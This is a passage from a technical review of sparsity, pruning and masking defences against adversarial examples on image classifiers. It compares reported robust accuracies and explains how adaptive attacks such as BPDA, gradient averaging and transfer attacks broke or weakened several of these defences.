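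Xiao and colleagues stated that they wanted adversarial examples to be "evasive rather than eliminated". They argued that BPDA would not help an attacker, because they knew of no smooth substitute for k-winners-take-all and the errors of any substitute would build up from layer to layer.

Their first theorem concerns a single layer with m inputs, l outputs and random Gaussian weights. Scaling an input up or down doesn't change the winners, so the theorem measures only the part d of a change that is perpendicular to the input x. If l is at least of the order of

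(m/γβ) · log(m/γβ),

then, with probability close to 1, every change with d²/‖x‖² ≥ β alters the set of winners. The wider the layer, the smaller the change that is sure to cause a jump.

A second theorem is meant to explain why such a discontinuous network can still learn. In a wide enough layer, any two training inputs will probably have no winners in common, so training can adjust the weights for one without disturbing the other. In practice, the sets of winners overlap a little.

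The first theorem shows that the winners change, but this doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. The theorem also applies to random weights, so it may not hold after training. A smaller sparsity ratio γ makes each jump larger but, at a given width, makes the jumps rarer. In the experiments, robust accuracy was highest at a γ of about 0.1.

These are the reported results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031 and γ = 0.1. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of five attacks.

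| Training | Activation function | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | k-winners-take-all | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | k-winners-take-all | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | ReLU | 79.7% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | k-winners-take-all | 76.6% | 55.0% |

### Averaging over the jumps

Tramèr and colleagues chose this defence because it took gradient masking to an extreme. If it had worked, it would have contradicted the common view that masking is a fundamental flaw. They noted that the attacks in the original evaluation ran for only 20 to 40 steps without restarts. The only black-box attacks were transfer attacks, which are often weak.

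They first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted how the network's scores changed as the input moved in a random direction. The scores stayed roughly constant on a series of plateaus and jumped between them, even though the input changed by at most 0.1%. Each gradient was correct only on its own plateau, so it couldn't guide the attack any further.

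Their final attack averages the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image, with noise of standard deviation 8/255, and takes 100 steps. (They introduce the idea as estimating gradients from differences in the loss, as a black-box attacker would, but the formula they print averages the network's own gradients.)

The two-unit example shows why averaging helps. When independent noise of standard deviation 0.031 is added to both activations, the second unit wins in about 41% of draws. Its gradient is −1 in those draws and 0 in the rest, so its average gradient is about −0.41, while the first unit's is about 0.59. From these averages, the attacker knows that lowering the first activation and raising the second will both reduce the output.

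The attack reduced the accuracy of the normally trained network from 13.1% to 0%, and that of the adversarially trained network from about 50% to 0.16%. Xiao and colleagues had measured 43.6% for adversarial training with ReLU. The new layer had therefore made adversarial training ineffective, probably because the attack used in training was too weak, as with thermometer encoding.

The attack needs two million gradients per image but no smooth substitute for the layer, so the argument about BPDA became irrelevant. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether such a substitute exists.

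### Attackers who never see the gradient

A defence that fails against white-box attackers might still stop weaker ones. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine defences, including k-winners-take-all, against attackers who could see only the defended network's predicted labels. The attacker starts with some share of the defender's training images, labels them by querying the defended network, and trains a substitute network on the results. The attacker then uses adversarial examples made for the substitute against the defended network.

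The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker runs PGD with momentum on the substitute. Neither network had adversarial training.

| Share of training images the attacker has | No defence | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 77.5% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 33.9% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 18.5% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 14.9% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 13.5% |

Mahmood and colleagues describe the defence as about equal to an undefended network or slightly worse. That fits their results on Fashion-MNIST, where the same attack left the two networks within six points of each other, but on CIFAR-10 the defended network did 24 points worse. They attribute that shortfall to the defended network's lower accuracy on clean images, 87.5% against 92.8%, which they put down to a difference between software libraries. A five-point gap on clean images could hardly explain the much larger gap under attack.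 The jumps may have made the network more fragile, as Tramèr and colleagues had suspected they could.

Xiao and colleagues reported a large advantage under transfer attacks. With ordinary training, their network kept 62.6% accuracy against examples made for another standard network, while the ReLU version kept 18.9%. In the most similar test by Mahmood and colleagues, where the attacker trained a substitute on the original labels and made no queries, their network kept 38.5% and the ReLU version 38.4%. The advantage Xiao and colleagues found may have depended on which network the examples were made for.

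### Stochastic activation pruning

k-winners-take-all always keeps the same units for the same input. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, made the choice random. They treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games the best strategy is generally a random one, because an opponent can prepare for any fixed choice.

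*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the procedure. For each layer, the defence draws r units at random, with replacement, choosing unit j with probability

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / (|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |h_K|),

where hⱼ is the unit's activation and K is the number of units in the layer. Units that never come up are set to zero. Unit j survives with probability 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, and the defence divides each surviving activation by that probability.

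With four activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and four draws, the largest activation has a 40% chance of being drawn each time and survives 87% of the time, while the smallest survives 34% of the time. The defence scales up the activations that survive, the largest to about 4.6 and the smallest to about 2.9. Each activation's average over many runs equals its original value, so the defence can be added to a trained network without further training.

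The game-theoretic argument shows that some random strategy is best, but not that this one is effective. Randomising helps if each possible draw has different weaknesses. Here every draw is a noisy version of the same network, so an attacker may find a single perturbation that fools most of them.

Athalye and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had broken stochastic activation pruning by averaging gradients over ten draws, and concluded that it added nothing to the underlying network. Dhillon, the defence's first author, and Carlini, one of the attackers, corrected this in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). They found that a flaw in the attackers' re-implementation had weakened the defence. The 2018 attack does not work against a correct version.

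A new attack using BPDA reduces accuracy to 0.1%, so the original verdict was right, but for two years the published evidence for it was wrong. The finding that ten draws were enough applies only to the weakened copy. An attack on a re-implemented defence needs checking as much as the defence does. The erratum is unusually convincing because people from both sides signed it.

### Sparse front ends and the linear theory

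Sparse-coding front ends rely on the first argument, that small perturbations can't reach silent units. They rewrite the image as a combination of a few standard patterns before passing it to the classifier. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) analyses the simplest case, in which the front end expresses an image of N values in a basis of N perpendicular patterns of unit length, keeps the K largest coefficients, sets the rest to zero and converts the result back to an image.

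The theory assumes that a clean image needs only K patterns, so the front end leaves it unchanged. An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can move the coefficient of pattern ψ by at most ε‖ψ‖₁. Let M be the largest ‖ψ‖₁ in the basis and λ the smallest coefficient that the front end keeps. The attacker can lower that coefficient to λ − εM and raise a silent one from zero to εM. The same patterns must therefore win whenever

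λ/ε > 2M.

This condition requires a wide gap, and the one between 1.00 and 0.99 was too small. As with sparse PCA, it helps if each pattern covers only a few pixels, so Marzi and colleagues prefer wavelets, which are small local patterns.

When the condition holds, only the part of the perturbation along the K winning patterns gets through. For a linear classifier with random weights, this reduces the effect of an attacker who ignores the front end to about K/N of what it would be without the front end. An attacker who knows about the front end can aim the whole budget at the winning patterns, but the effect still grows only as K times a power of log N.

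In the earlier linear example, the attacker could move the score of a 3,072-value image by 0.96. If the front end keeps only 2% of the coefficients, or 61, an attacker who ignores it moves the score by about 0.02. If each pattern covers 16 values evenly and the patterns don't overlap, an attacker who knows about the front end can move the score by about 0.06, a sixteenth of the original shift. This requires every kept coefficient to exceed 0.25.

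Marzi and colleagues tested a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values from −1 to 1 and ε = 0.25. Without the front end, the attack reduced accuracy from 98.20% to 0%. When the front end kept 2% of the coefficients, accuracy was 98.59% on clean images, 97.31% against an attacker who ignored the front end and 94.62% against one who took it into account.

The last attack treated the winning patterns as fixed. When the front end kept more coefficients, this supposedly stronger attack did less damage than the one that ignored the front end. Marzi and colleagues explain that it was then "attacking the 'wrong subspace'" because the winning patterns had changed. They say better iterative attacks would be easy to devise, but leave them out because nobody would want to keep that many coefficients. At 2% the condition holds only approximately, so such an attack might lower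 the 94.62% too.

Handwritten digits also suit the theory, since most of each image is blank. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018), by the same four researchers, extends the analysis to neural networks by treating them as linear near each input. This works if the perturbation switches few ReLU units on or off. The experiments are again on MNIST.

### An overcomplete encoder

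Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, took the idea to colour photographs. They cut each CIFAR-10 image into overlapping patches of 4 × 4 pixels, or 48 values, and learned a dictionary of 500 patterns from clean images. A dictionary with more patterns than input values is called overcomplete, and it usually contains a few patterns that match a given patch strongly. The encoder handles each patch in four steps:

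1. Compute how strongly the patch matches each of the 500 patterns.
2. Keep the 50 strongest matches and set the rest to zero.
3. Drop each of these at random with probability 95%.
4. Set any remaining match smaller than 3ε‖d‖₁ to zero, where d is the pattern, and replace the others with their sign times ‖d‖₁.

The attacker can move a match by at most ε‖d‖₁, so the threshold prevents the attacker from turning a positive output into a negative one. The attacker can still push a match across the threshold or into the top 50, but a match that enters the top 50 has only a 5% chance of surviving the random dropping. A decoder then turns the codes into an array the size of the original image for an ordinary classifier. The decoder and classifier train together on clean images, and the system averages its predictions over ten runs.

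Steps 2 to 4 all disturb gradients. For the white-box attack, Bakiskan and colleagues let gradients flow back only through matches that survived steps 2 and 3. For step 4, they used BPDA with either the identity or a smooth curve as the substitute, and averaged over 40 draws at each of the attack's 20 steps. At ε = 8/255, the defence's accuracy was 63.72% with the identity and 61.28% with the curve.

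They also trained a second decoder to rebuild the original image, paired it with the real encoder, and attacked this copy while treating the encoder and decoder together as the identity. The resulting images reduced the real system's accuracy to 39.53%. Examples made for an adversarially trained classifier, with no knowledge of the front end, reduced it to 57.76%, which was also lower than under the white-box attack. Both results are clear signs of masked gradients.

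They also removed one step at a time and retrained the system, which helps to separate robustness from masking.

| Version | Clean accuracy | White-box attack | Transfer from copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.06% | 61.28% | 39.53% |
| Without threshold and signs | 81.68% | 38.48% | 37.95% |
| Without random dropping | 76.93% | 76.61% | 34.68% |
| Without the top-50 selection | 65.72% | 23.35% | 29.95% |

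The threshold and signs add 23 points of accuracy against the white-box attack but less than two against the transfer attack, so most of their apparent benefit came from gradient masking. Without random dropping, the white-box attack barely works, yet the transfer attack halves accuracy. Only the top-50 selection matters under both attacks. Removing it lowers the worst accuracy under attack from 39.53% to 23.35%, although clean accuracy falls by almost as much.

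Bakiskan and colleagues call the defence competitive with adversarial training, which kept between 42.05% and 45.79% accuracy with the same classifier. Coming within a few points of adversarial training would be an achievement, because their defence needs no adversarial examples in training. But the strongest attack they found was indirect, and a better substitute for the encoder's gradient might lower the defence's accuracy further.

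None of these defences has been shown to survive an independent adaptive attack. Such attacks reduced the accuracy of both k-winners-take-all and stochastic activation pruning to almost zero. The accuracies of 94.62% on handwritten digits and 39.53% on CIFAR-10 were measured against the designers' own attacks. The strongest argument for sparse activations is still the condition λ/ε > 2M, which guarantees that the winners stay the same under any attack, but only for images whose strongest patterns exceed the rest by a wide margin.

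## Sparse weights

Pruning permanently deletes connections from a network, mostly to save memory and energy. A pruned network is easier to test than one with sparse activations because it is an ordinary network with some weights set to zero. An attacker can run PGD or AutoAttack on it without modifying the attack.

People often confuse three claims about pruning, and the evidence for them varies widely in strength. The claims are that pruning a normally trained network makes it robust, that pruning an adversarially trained network leaves its robustness intact, and that keeping a network sparse during adversarial training makes it more robust on images it has not seen.

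### Masks, ratios and filters

Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, write a pruned network's weights as θ ⊙ m. Here θ is the list of p weights, m is a mask of zeros and ones of the same length, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. A pruning ratio s leaves

k = p(1 − s)

weights, so a network with ten million weights keeps one million at 90%. Nobody can search all masks of that size for the best one, so every method takes a shortcut. The simplest deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Most methods then fine-tune the network, which means training the surviving weights further.

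Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights anywhere in the network. Structured pruning deletes whole filters, the groups of weights that each compute one channel of a convolutional layer. Removing filters makes the network smaller on any hardware, while scattered zeros speed it up substantially only on specialised hardware. However, unstructured pruning reduces accuracy less at the same pruning ratio.

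### Why fewer weights might help

In the linear example, deleting half of the 3,072 equal weights halves the largest shift an attacker can cause in the score, from 0.96 to 0.48. But it also deletes half of the terms that make up the score. Pruning helps only if it reduces the attacker's shift proportionally more than it reduces the score.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, start from this linear case and find that the effect of sparsity depends on the attack's norm. The shift an ℓ∞ attacker can cause grows with ‖w‖₁, and the shift an ℓ₂ attacker can cause grows with ‖w‖₂. If a classifier has one weight of 1 and a hundred of 0.01, deleting the small ones halves ‖w‖₁, from 2 to 1, but lowers ‖w‖₂ only from 1.005 to 1. Sparsity should therefore help linear classifiers mainly against ℓ∞ attacks, as it did with sparse PCA, and their experiments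 with linear classifiers of handwritten digits showed this pattern.

For a deep ReLU network, they use a bound on its local Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a small change near a given input. Let g_a(x) be the score of the predicted class a, and g_b(x) that of another class b. No perturbation smaller than

(g_a(x) − g_b(x)) / L

can make b overtake a, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores. (The formula holds inside the region where L applies.) For an ℓ∞ attacker,

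L ≤ ‖w_a − w_b‖₁ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖W_{d−1}‖,

where w_a and w_b are the final-layer weights of the two classes, and ‖W_j‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit in layer j. Deleting a weight from any of the layers W₁ to W_{d−1} can never raise this product and may lower it.

A small network shows where the benefit stops. It has one hidden ReLU unit with incoming weights of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and its score is the unit's output minus 0.5. Image A (0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) and image B (0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) both belong to the positive class.

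| Connections kept | Bound on L | Score of A | Budget needed to flip A | Score of B | Budget needed to flip B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Largest two | 1.6 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Largest one | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.30 | Already wrong |

Deleting the two smallest weights lowers the bound by 20% and A's score by only 6%, so A becomes harder to attack. Deleting the next weight lowers the bound by another 38% but cuts A's remaining score by more than half, and the network now gets B wrong without any attack.

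Guo and colleagues also prove that if each weight is deleted at random with some probability, their bound on the expected value of L shrinks as that probability rises. In their proof sketch, the shrinkage comes from the chance that every unit in the last hidden layer becomes inactive, which would leave a network whose output doesn't depend on its input. One of the networks they test has hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. With 90% of the weights deleted at random, a unit in the second layer loses all its inputs with probability 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 trillion, and this would have to happen to all 100 units. The theorem therefore has almost no bearing on pruning in practice, and the product of norms is the useful part.

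Even that product depends directly on the size of the weights and only indirectly on their number. Fine-tuning can enlarge the remaining weights and undo the reduction. In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) restate the bound and set p = 0 to draw a conclusion about the number of non-zero weights. This step doesn't follow, because their theorem covers only the norms for ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ attacks.

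### Pruning a normally trained network

Guo and colleagues tested two small networks on MNIST and two deeper ones on CIFAR-10, all trained without adversarial examples. They repeatedly deleted the smallest weights and retrained the rest. Accuracy under FGSM rose with the pruning ratio, and so did the average ℓ₂ distance an attack needed to change the label. Both fell once the networks became too sparse.

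Robustness can start to fall while clean accuracy still looks fine. Guo and colleagues also tested two heavily compressed MNIST networks from an earlier paper that two of them co-wrote. DeepFool, the second attack in the table, looks for the smallest ℓ₂ perturbation that changes the label.

| Network | Weights deleted | Accuracy under FGSM | Average distance under DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | None | 26.6% | 1.39 |
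| LeNet-300-100 | 98.21% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | None | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.07% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The sparse LeNet-300-100 is more robust by one measure and less robust by the other, so a single attack could have supported either conclusion.

None of this shows that pruning works as a defence. The only ℓ∞ attacks were FGSM and a randomised version of it, both weaker than PGD. The ℓ₂ evidence is somewhat better because it includes Carlini and Wagner's much stronger attack. Guo and colleagues also computed CLEVER scores, which Goodfellow showed to be unreliable. They cite two other papers from 2018 that reached opposite conclusions about how pruning affects robustness.

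Moderate pruning seems to move the decision boundary a little further from the data, but an attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would probably still succeed.

### Pruning a robust network

The evidence is much better for the more modest goal of keeping a network's existing robustness. It isn't obvious that this should work. Piras and colleagues point out that a robust classifier has to draw a more complicated boundary than an ordinary one, which gets harder with fewer weights.

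Deleting the smallest weights assumes that small weights matter least. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, let adversarial training decide instead:

1. Train the full network adversarially.
2. Give every weight an importance score, initially proportional to the weight itself.
3. Freeze the weights. On each forward pass, use only the k weights with the highest scores in absolute value, and on the backward pass adjust all the scores to reduce the loss on adversarial examples.
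4. Delete the weights with the lowest scores and fine-tune the others adversarially.

The initial scores matter a great deal. When they were random, a network pruned to 90% kept about 45% robust accuracy, no better than a sparse network trained from scratch.

The next table gives robust accuracy for VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack with ε = 8/255, 50 steps and 10 restarts. The full network had 51.9% robust accuracy.

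| Weights deleted | Learned scores | Smallest weights deleted | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49.5% | 47.7% | 45.6% |
| 95% | 48.7% | 45.2% | 42.3% |
| 99% | 41.7% | 34.1% | 24.6% |

Learned scores preserve most of the robustness at a 95% pruning ratio, and their advantage grows with the ratio. But none of these pruned networks beats the full one. Structured pruning reduces robustness far more. Removing half of the filters lowered robust accuracy from 51% to 38.0%, even with learned scores.

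Sehwag and colleagues repeated the test with up to 1,000 PGD steps and 100 restarts, and with an ensemble that included gradient-free attacks. The pruned networks followed the same trend as the full ones. The team also pruned networks trained for certified accuracy, which a weak attack can't overstate. For one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, certified accuracy was 45.5% before pruning, 47.0% with 90% of the weights pruned and 39.4% with 99% pruned. Deleting the smallest weights instead gave 46.9% at 90% pruning, so the learned scores account for little of that small gain.

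Wang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that sparsity improves robustness. They used four methods to prune adversarially trained networks by 30%, 60% or 90%, then retrained them adversarially and attacked them with 100-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, only 4 of the 31 pruned networks were more robust than the network they came from, and the largest gain was about half a percentage point. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, 14 of 19 improved, by up to 2.8 points. The pruned networks' extra round of adversarial training may explain part of the improvement.

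Much of the research on robust pruning relies on tests weaker than AutoAttack. Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 methods and counted nine whose original papers used AutoAttack, though their table marks ten. Some of the others predate AutoAttack. The original experiments also differ too much to compare directly, so they built a public benchmark that re-tests pruned networks under the same conditions with more reliable attacks. The benchmark focuses on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

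### Staying sparse during adversarial training

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test set peaks and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. This is called robust overfitting. Sparsity might fix it, because a network with fewer weights has less room to memorise its training examples.

*Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes Flying Bird, which starts from a random sparse mask and changes it during adversarial training. Every 2,000 training steps, it deletes some of the smallest weights and restores the same number of deleted connections, choosing those with the largest gradients. A variant, Flying Bird+, also changes the number of weights. It deletes more when the gap between training and validation accuracy widens, and restores more when the validation loss stops improving.

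In tests of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255, the dense network's accuracy fell from 51.10% at its peak to 43.61% at the end of training. With Flying Bird+, accuracy fell from 51.70% to 47.51% at 80% sparsity and from 50.88% to 49.27% at 90%.

AutoAttack shows the gain more clearly. These are the results at 80% sparsity. "Peak" means the point in training with the best robust accuracy on held-out validation images.

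| Network | CIFAR-10, peak | CIFAR-10, end | CIFAR-100, peak | CIFAR-100, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 47.41% | 41.59% | 23.16% | 17.68% |
| Flying Bird | 47.55% | 43.57% | 22.74% | 19.44% |
| Flying Bird+ | 47.06% | 44.09% | 22.90% | 20.31% |

The three networks are practically tied at the peak. Sparsity helps only when training continues past the peak and the final network is kept. Keeping the best dense checkpoint instead requires only a validation set and gives 47.41%, more than three points above the final Flying Bird+ network.

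Chen and colleagues also ran the right control, a smaller dense network with as many weights as the sparse one. With its size matched to 80% sparsity, the small network's accuracy under PGD fell 4.86 points from its peak, against 7.49 for the full network and 4.19 for Flying Bird+. So the smaller number of weights explains most of the reduction in overfitting. But the small network also had a lower peak, at 49.04%, which the sparse network avoided. Training the sparse network took about 84% fewer arithmetic operations than training the full one. This saving is a better argument for the method than its robustness, provided the hardware can exploit scattered zeros.

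### Sparse spiking networks

Unlike pruned networks, spiking networks lack ordinary gradients. They imitate the pulses of nerve cells to save energy. A spiking unit adds up its input over several time steps and outputs 1 when the total passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. This step function has no useful derivative, so training uses a smooth substitute called a surrogate gradient. Attackers also need a surrogate gradient, as in BPDA.

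Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, note that many evaluations attack a network using the surrogate gradient it was trained with, which may be a poor choice for the attack. They instead try several surrogates in turn until one succeeds. On a 90% sparse network for Tiny-ImageNet at ε = 4/255, an existing attack for spiking networks reduced accuracy to 15.7%, while PGD with several surrogates reduced it to 9.2%.

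One approach trains a dense network adversarially, prunes it, converts its units to spiking ones and fine-tunes the result adversarially. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the dense spiking network kept 27.9% accuracy under PGD with several surrogates, and a 70% sparse one kept 28.2%. At 99% sparsity, accuracy was 9.2% when pruning deleted the smallest weights and 22.9% with a method that also learns how much to prune from each layer. The network pruned by the second method used an estimated 8.6 times less energy than the dense version.

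The absolute figures are low partly because the adversarial training used a budget of only 2/255. When Schmolli and colleagues trained the original network at 8/255, a 90% sparse spiking network kept 40.0%, but its clean accuracy fell from 89.5% to 83.2%.

### Without adversarial training

Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 methods, 25 of which use adversarial training at some stage. The original evaluation of the other method used only FGSM and PGD with at most ten steps.

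Sehwag and colleagues took a normally trained VGG-16 with 0% robust accuracy, deleted half of its weights without changing the rest, and got 43.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with 51.9% for the adversarially trained network. They chose which weights to delete by minimising the loss on adversarial examples. This is also adversarial training, except that it learns which of millions of weights to keep instead of adjusting their values. The result therefore does not show that sparsity itself gives robustness. A mask chosen only for clean accuracy would test that, but their comparison gives only clean accuracy for such a mask.

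The benefit of a mask from a robust network depends on the weights that come with it. Schmolli and colleagues trained a 90% sparse spiking network from scratch with such a mask, and it had 9.7% accuracy under attack. A network with random connections had 11.9%, and one that inherited both the mask and the weights had 26.1%. All three had adversarial training. Chen and colleagues also found little benefit from robust masks alone when they trained sparse networks adversarially on CIFAR-100. At 90% sparsity, peak robust accuracy was 25.83% with masks from normal training and 25.34% with masks from adversarial training.

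The theory behind sparse weights holds up better than their use as a defence. A network is harder to attack if the product of its layers' norms is small relative to its margins, but a designer can limit those norms directly without removing any weights.

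## Masking features and image regions

Pruning deletes weights, while masking leaves the weights alone and hides some of the values that pass through the network. A mask sets chosen pixels, features or whole channels to zero, or to a neutral value such as mid-grey. If h is the list of original values, the next layer receives

m ⊙ h,

where m has a 0 for every hidden value and a 1 for every value that stays. Some defences also use numbers in between, which weaken a value without removing it.

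How a defence chooses m determines what an attacker has to do. A fixed mask is the same for every input, so it is part of the network and ordinary PGD works unchanged. A random mask, such as the one in stochastic activation pruning, changes on every run, so the attacker averages over the draws with EOT. An input-dependent mask m(x) can keep different features for different images, but a perturbation can then change what the mask hides as well as the values that get through.

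### DeepCloak

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *DeepCloak*, used a fixed mask. They reasoned that attackers exploit features that the classifier has learned but doesn't need, and that these features should change most under attack. Their method works on a trained network, without retraining:

1. Compute an adversarial example x′ for each training image x.
2. Record the features g(x) and g(x′) that enter the final linear layer.
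3. For each feature, add up |g(x) − g(x′)| over all the images.
4. Set the features with the largest totals to zero for every future input.

The CIFAR-10 tests used a 164-layer network with 256 features before its last layer. Masking 1% of them (two or three features) raised accuracy under FGSM from 29.61% to 39.23% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 93.72%. Masking 2% gave 42.34% under FGSM and 91.32% on clean images, and masking more brought no further gain. Other networks benefited much less. With 10% of the features masked, accuracy under FGSM rose from 23.60% to 26.32% for a VGG network and from 55.86% to 58.39% for a small network on MNIST.

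The undefended network kept almost 30% accuracy under FGSM, the only attack tested, whereas ordinary networks keep 0% under AutoAttack, so a gain of ten points is weak evidence of robustness. Gao and colleagues also seem to have computed the adversarial examples once and reused them for every version of the network, in which case the attacker didn't know about the mask. An attacker who did know could perturb the other 250 or so features instead, and nothing in the design would make this harder for PGD.

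The ranking in step 3 is also flawed because it ignores the weights of the final layer. It can rank a feature that moves a lot but is harmless because its weight is close to zero above one that moves only a little but has a large enough weight to change the label.

### Channel suppression

Gao and colleagues also tried a separate mask for each class, which did slightly worse when they masked few features. Four years later, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) used class-specific masks again in channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS). Their paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, reports that adversarial examples activate a network's channels more strongly and more uniformly than clean images do. Adversarial training corrects the strength but not the uniformity.

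CAS adds a small auxiliary classifier to some of the later layers. Each classifier predicts the label from its layer's activations, and CAS then rescales each channel according to its importance for the predicted class. The whole network is trained adversarially, with a loss that combines the final and auxiliary predictions.

In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with two CAS modules on CIFAR-10, using 100 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. They let the attacker choose the weighting of the combined loss, whereas Bai and colleagues had used the same weighting as in training.

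| Predictions that the attack targets | Accuracy with CAS |
|---|---|
| Final prediction only | 88.24% |
| Final and auxiliary predictions, equally weighted | 56.02% |
| Both auxiliary predictions only | 46.55% |
| First auxiliary prediction only | 43.22% |

The network classified 86.73% of clean images correctly and was even more accurate under the attack on its final prediction. The most damaging attack did not target the final prediction. If a perturbation fools the first auxiliary classifier, the CAS module strengthens the channels for the wrong class, and the later layers receive little other information. The same network without CAS kept 44.72% accuracy under attack, so the modules had made it slightly less robust.

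CIFS, a rival method from Yan and colleagues, also relies on an auxiliary classifier, but it weights the channels by how much they raise the scores of the two most likely classes. When only the most likely class was used, the auxiliary and final predictions were both 47.24% accurate, which suggests that the same images fooled both. With two classes, the auxiliary prediction was wrong but the final prediction was right for about 6% of the images.

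CIFS kept 48.70% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack, four points more than the plain network. Those figures come from the end of training, when robust overfitting has lowered the plain network's accuracy. At each network's best point in training, CIFS reached 49.76% and the plain network 49.47%. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, the plain network did better, with 54.17% against 52.03% for CIFS. As with Flying Bird, stopping training earlier improves robustness about as much as changing the architecture.

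### Hiding patches and rebuilding them

A masked autoencoder cuts an image into square patches, hides a random share of them, and learns to rebuild the hidden patches from the visible ones. It rebuilds them using attention, weights that determine how much each patch draws on every other patch.

Purifying an image by replacing its hidden patches with rebuilt ones discards the perturbation in those patches, but the visible patches are still perturbed, and the rebuilt patches depend on them. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *AMRM-Pure* that imperceptible perturbations badly damage the rebuilt patches, because attention shifts to distant and unrelated parts of the image.

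They turned this weakness into a signal. Their purifier doesn't paste in any rebuilt patches. It hides some patches, measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds them, and changes the whole input a little to reduce that error:

x ← clip(x − λ · sign(∇L(x))),

where L is the reconstruction error, λ is the step size, and the clipping limits the total change. This is PGD run by the defender, to lower a loss instead of raising it. The adjusted image then goes to an ordinary classifier.

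The paper includes a theorem that the reconstruction error of an attacked image is at least half that of the clean image, plus a term that grows with the shift in attention, minus a constant. A low error therefore limits how far attention can have moved, provided the constant is small. The theorem doesn't cover the classifier, which could still misclassify an image that the autoencoder reconstructs well.

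The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10 and ε = 8/255. MaskDiT is a diffusion model that also learns by rebuilding hidden patches. The fine-tuned versions had further training on adversarial examples made against the purifier and classifier together.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | BPDA with EOT | AutoAttack | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 88.57% | 78.89% | 40.65% | 40.53% |
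| Masked autoencoder, fine-tuned | 90.09% | 80.17% | 47.15% | 45.15% |
| MaskDiT | 92.03% | 83.44% | 64.97% | 50.57% |
| MaskDiT, fine-tuned | 93.11% | 85.41% | 75.83% | 62.13% |

The best version of Dou and colleagues' purifier would lead RobustBench if its 75.83% under AutoAttack were reliable. They use the AutoAttack results to compare their purifier with adversarial training, although they say that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers. The fairer figure is 62.13%, about level with the 63.35% of the best adversarially trained network in their comparison. That is still good for a purifier, since the diffusion purifiers DiffPure and ADBM scored 42.20% and 47.70% on the same test with a larger classifier.

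Adjusting the input seems to matter. When Dou and colleagues used the fine-tuned MaskDiT in the same way as DiffPure, accuracy was only 47.57%.

A stronger attack would probably lower the 62.13% figure. The sign function in the update is flat except for one jump, so an exact derivative treats each correction as a constant. BPDA also does this when it replaces the purifier with the identity. If the code follows the printed formula, the two attacks should therefore perform about equally well. Their results differ by 23 points, so at least one of them probably worked differently. An attack that uses a smooth substitute for the sign function might do better than either.

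The result also depends heavily on the number of time steps in the diffusion model. The fine-tuned version kept 51.34% with 20 steps, 62.13% with 25 and 58.22% with 30. The tests used 512 images, too many for chance to explain the increase between 20 and 25 steps.

Dou and colleagues designed their own attack, which looks for images that fool the classifier while keeping the reconstruction error low. It was weaker than plain PGD, and they conclude that the two goals conflict. All of these figures come from their paper, which contains at least one mistake. It reports 27.59% on SVHN for the plain masked autoencoder in one place and 55.90% in another, but the second figure belongs to the fine-tuned MaskDiT.

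### An attacker confined to one patch

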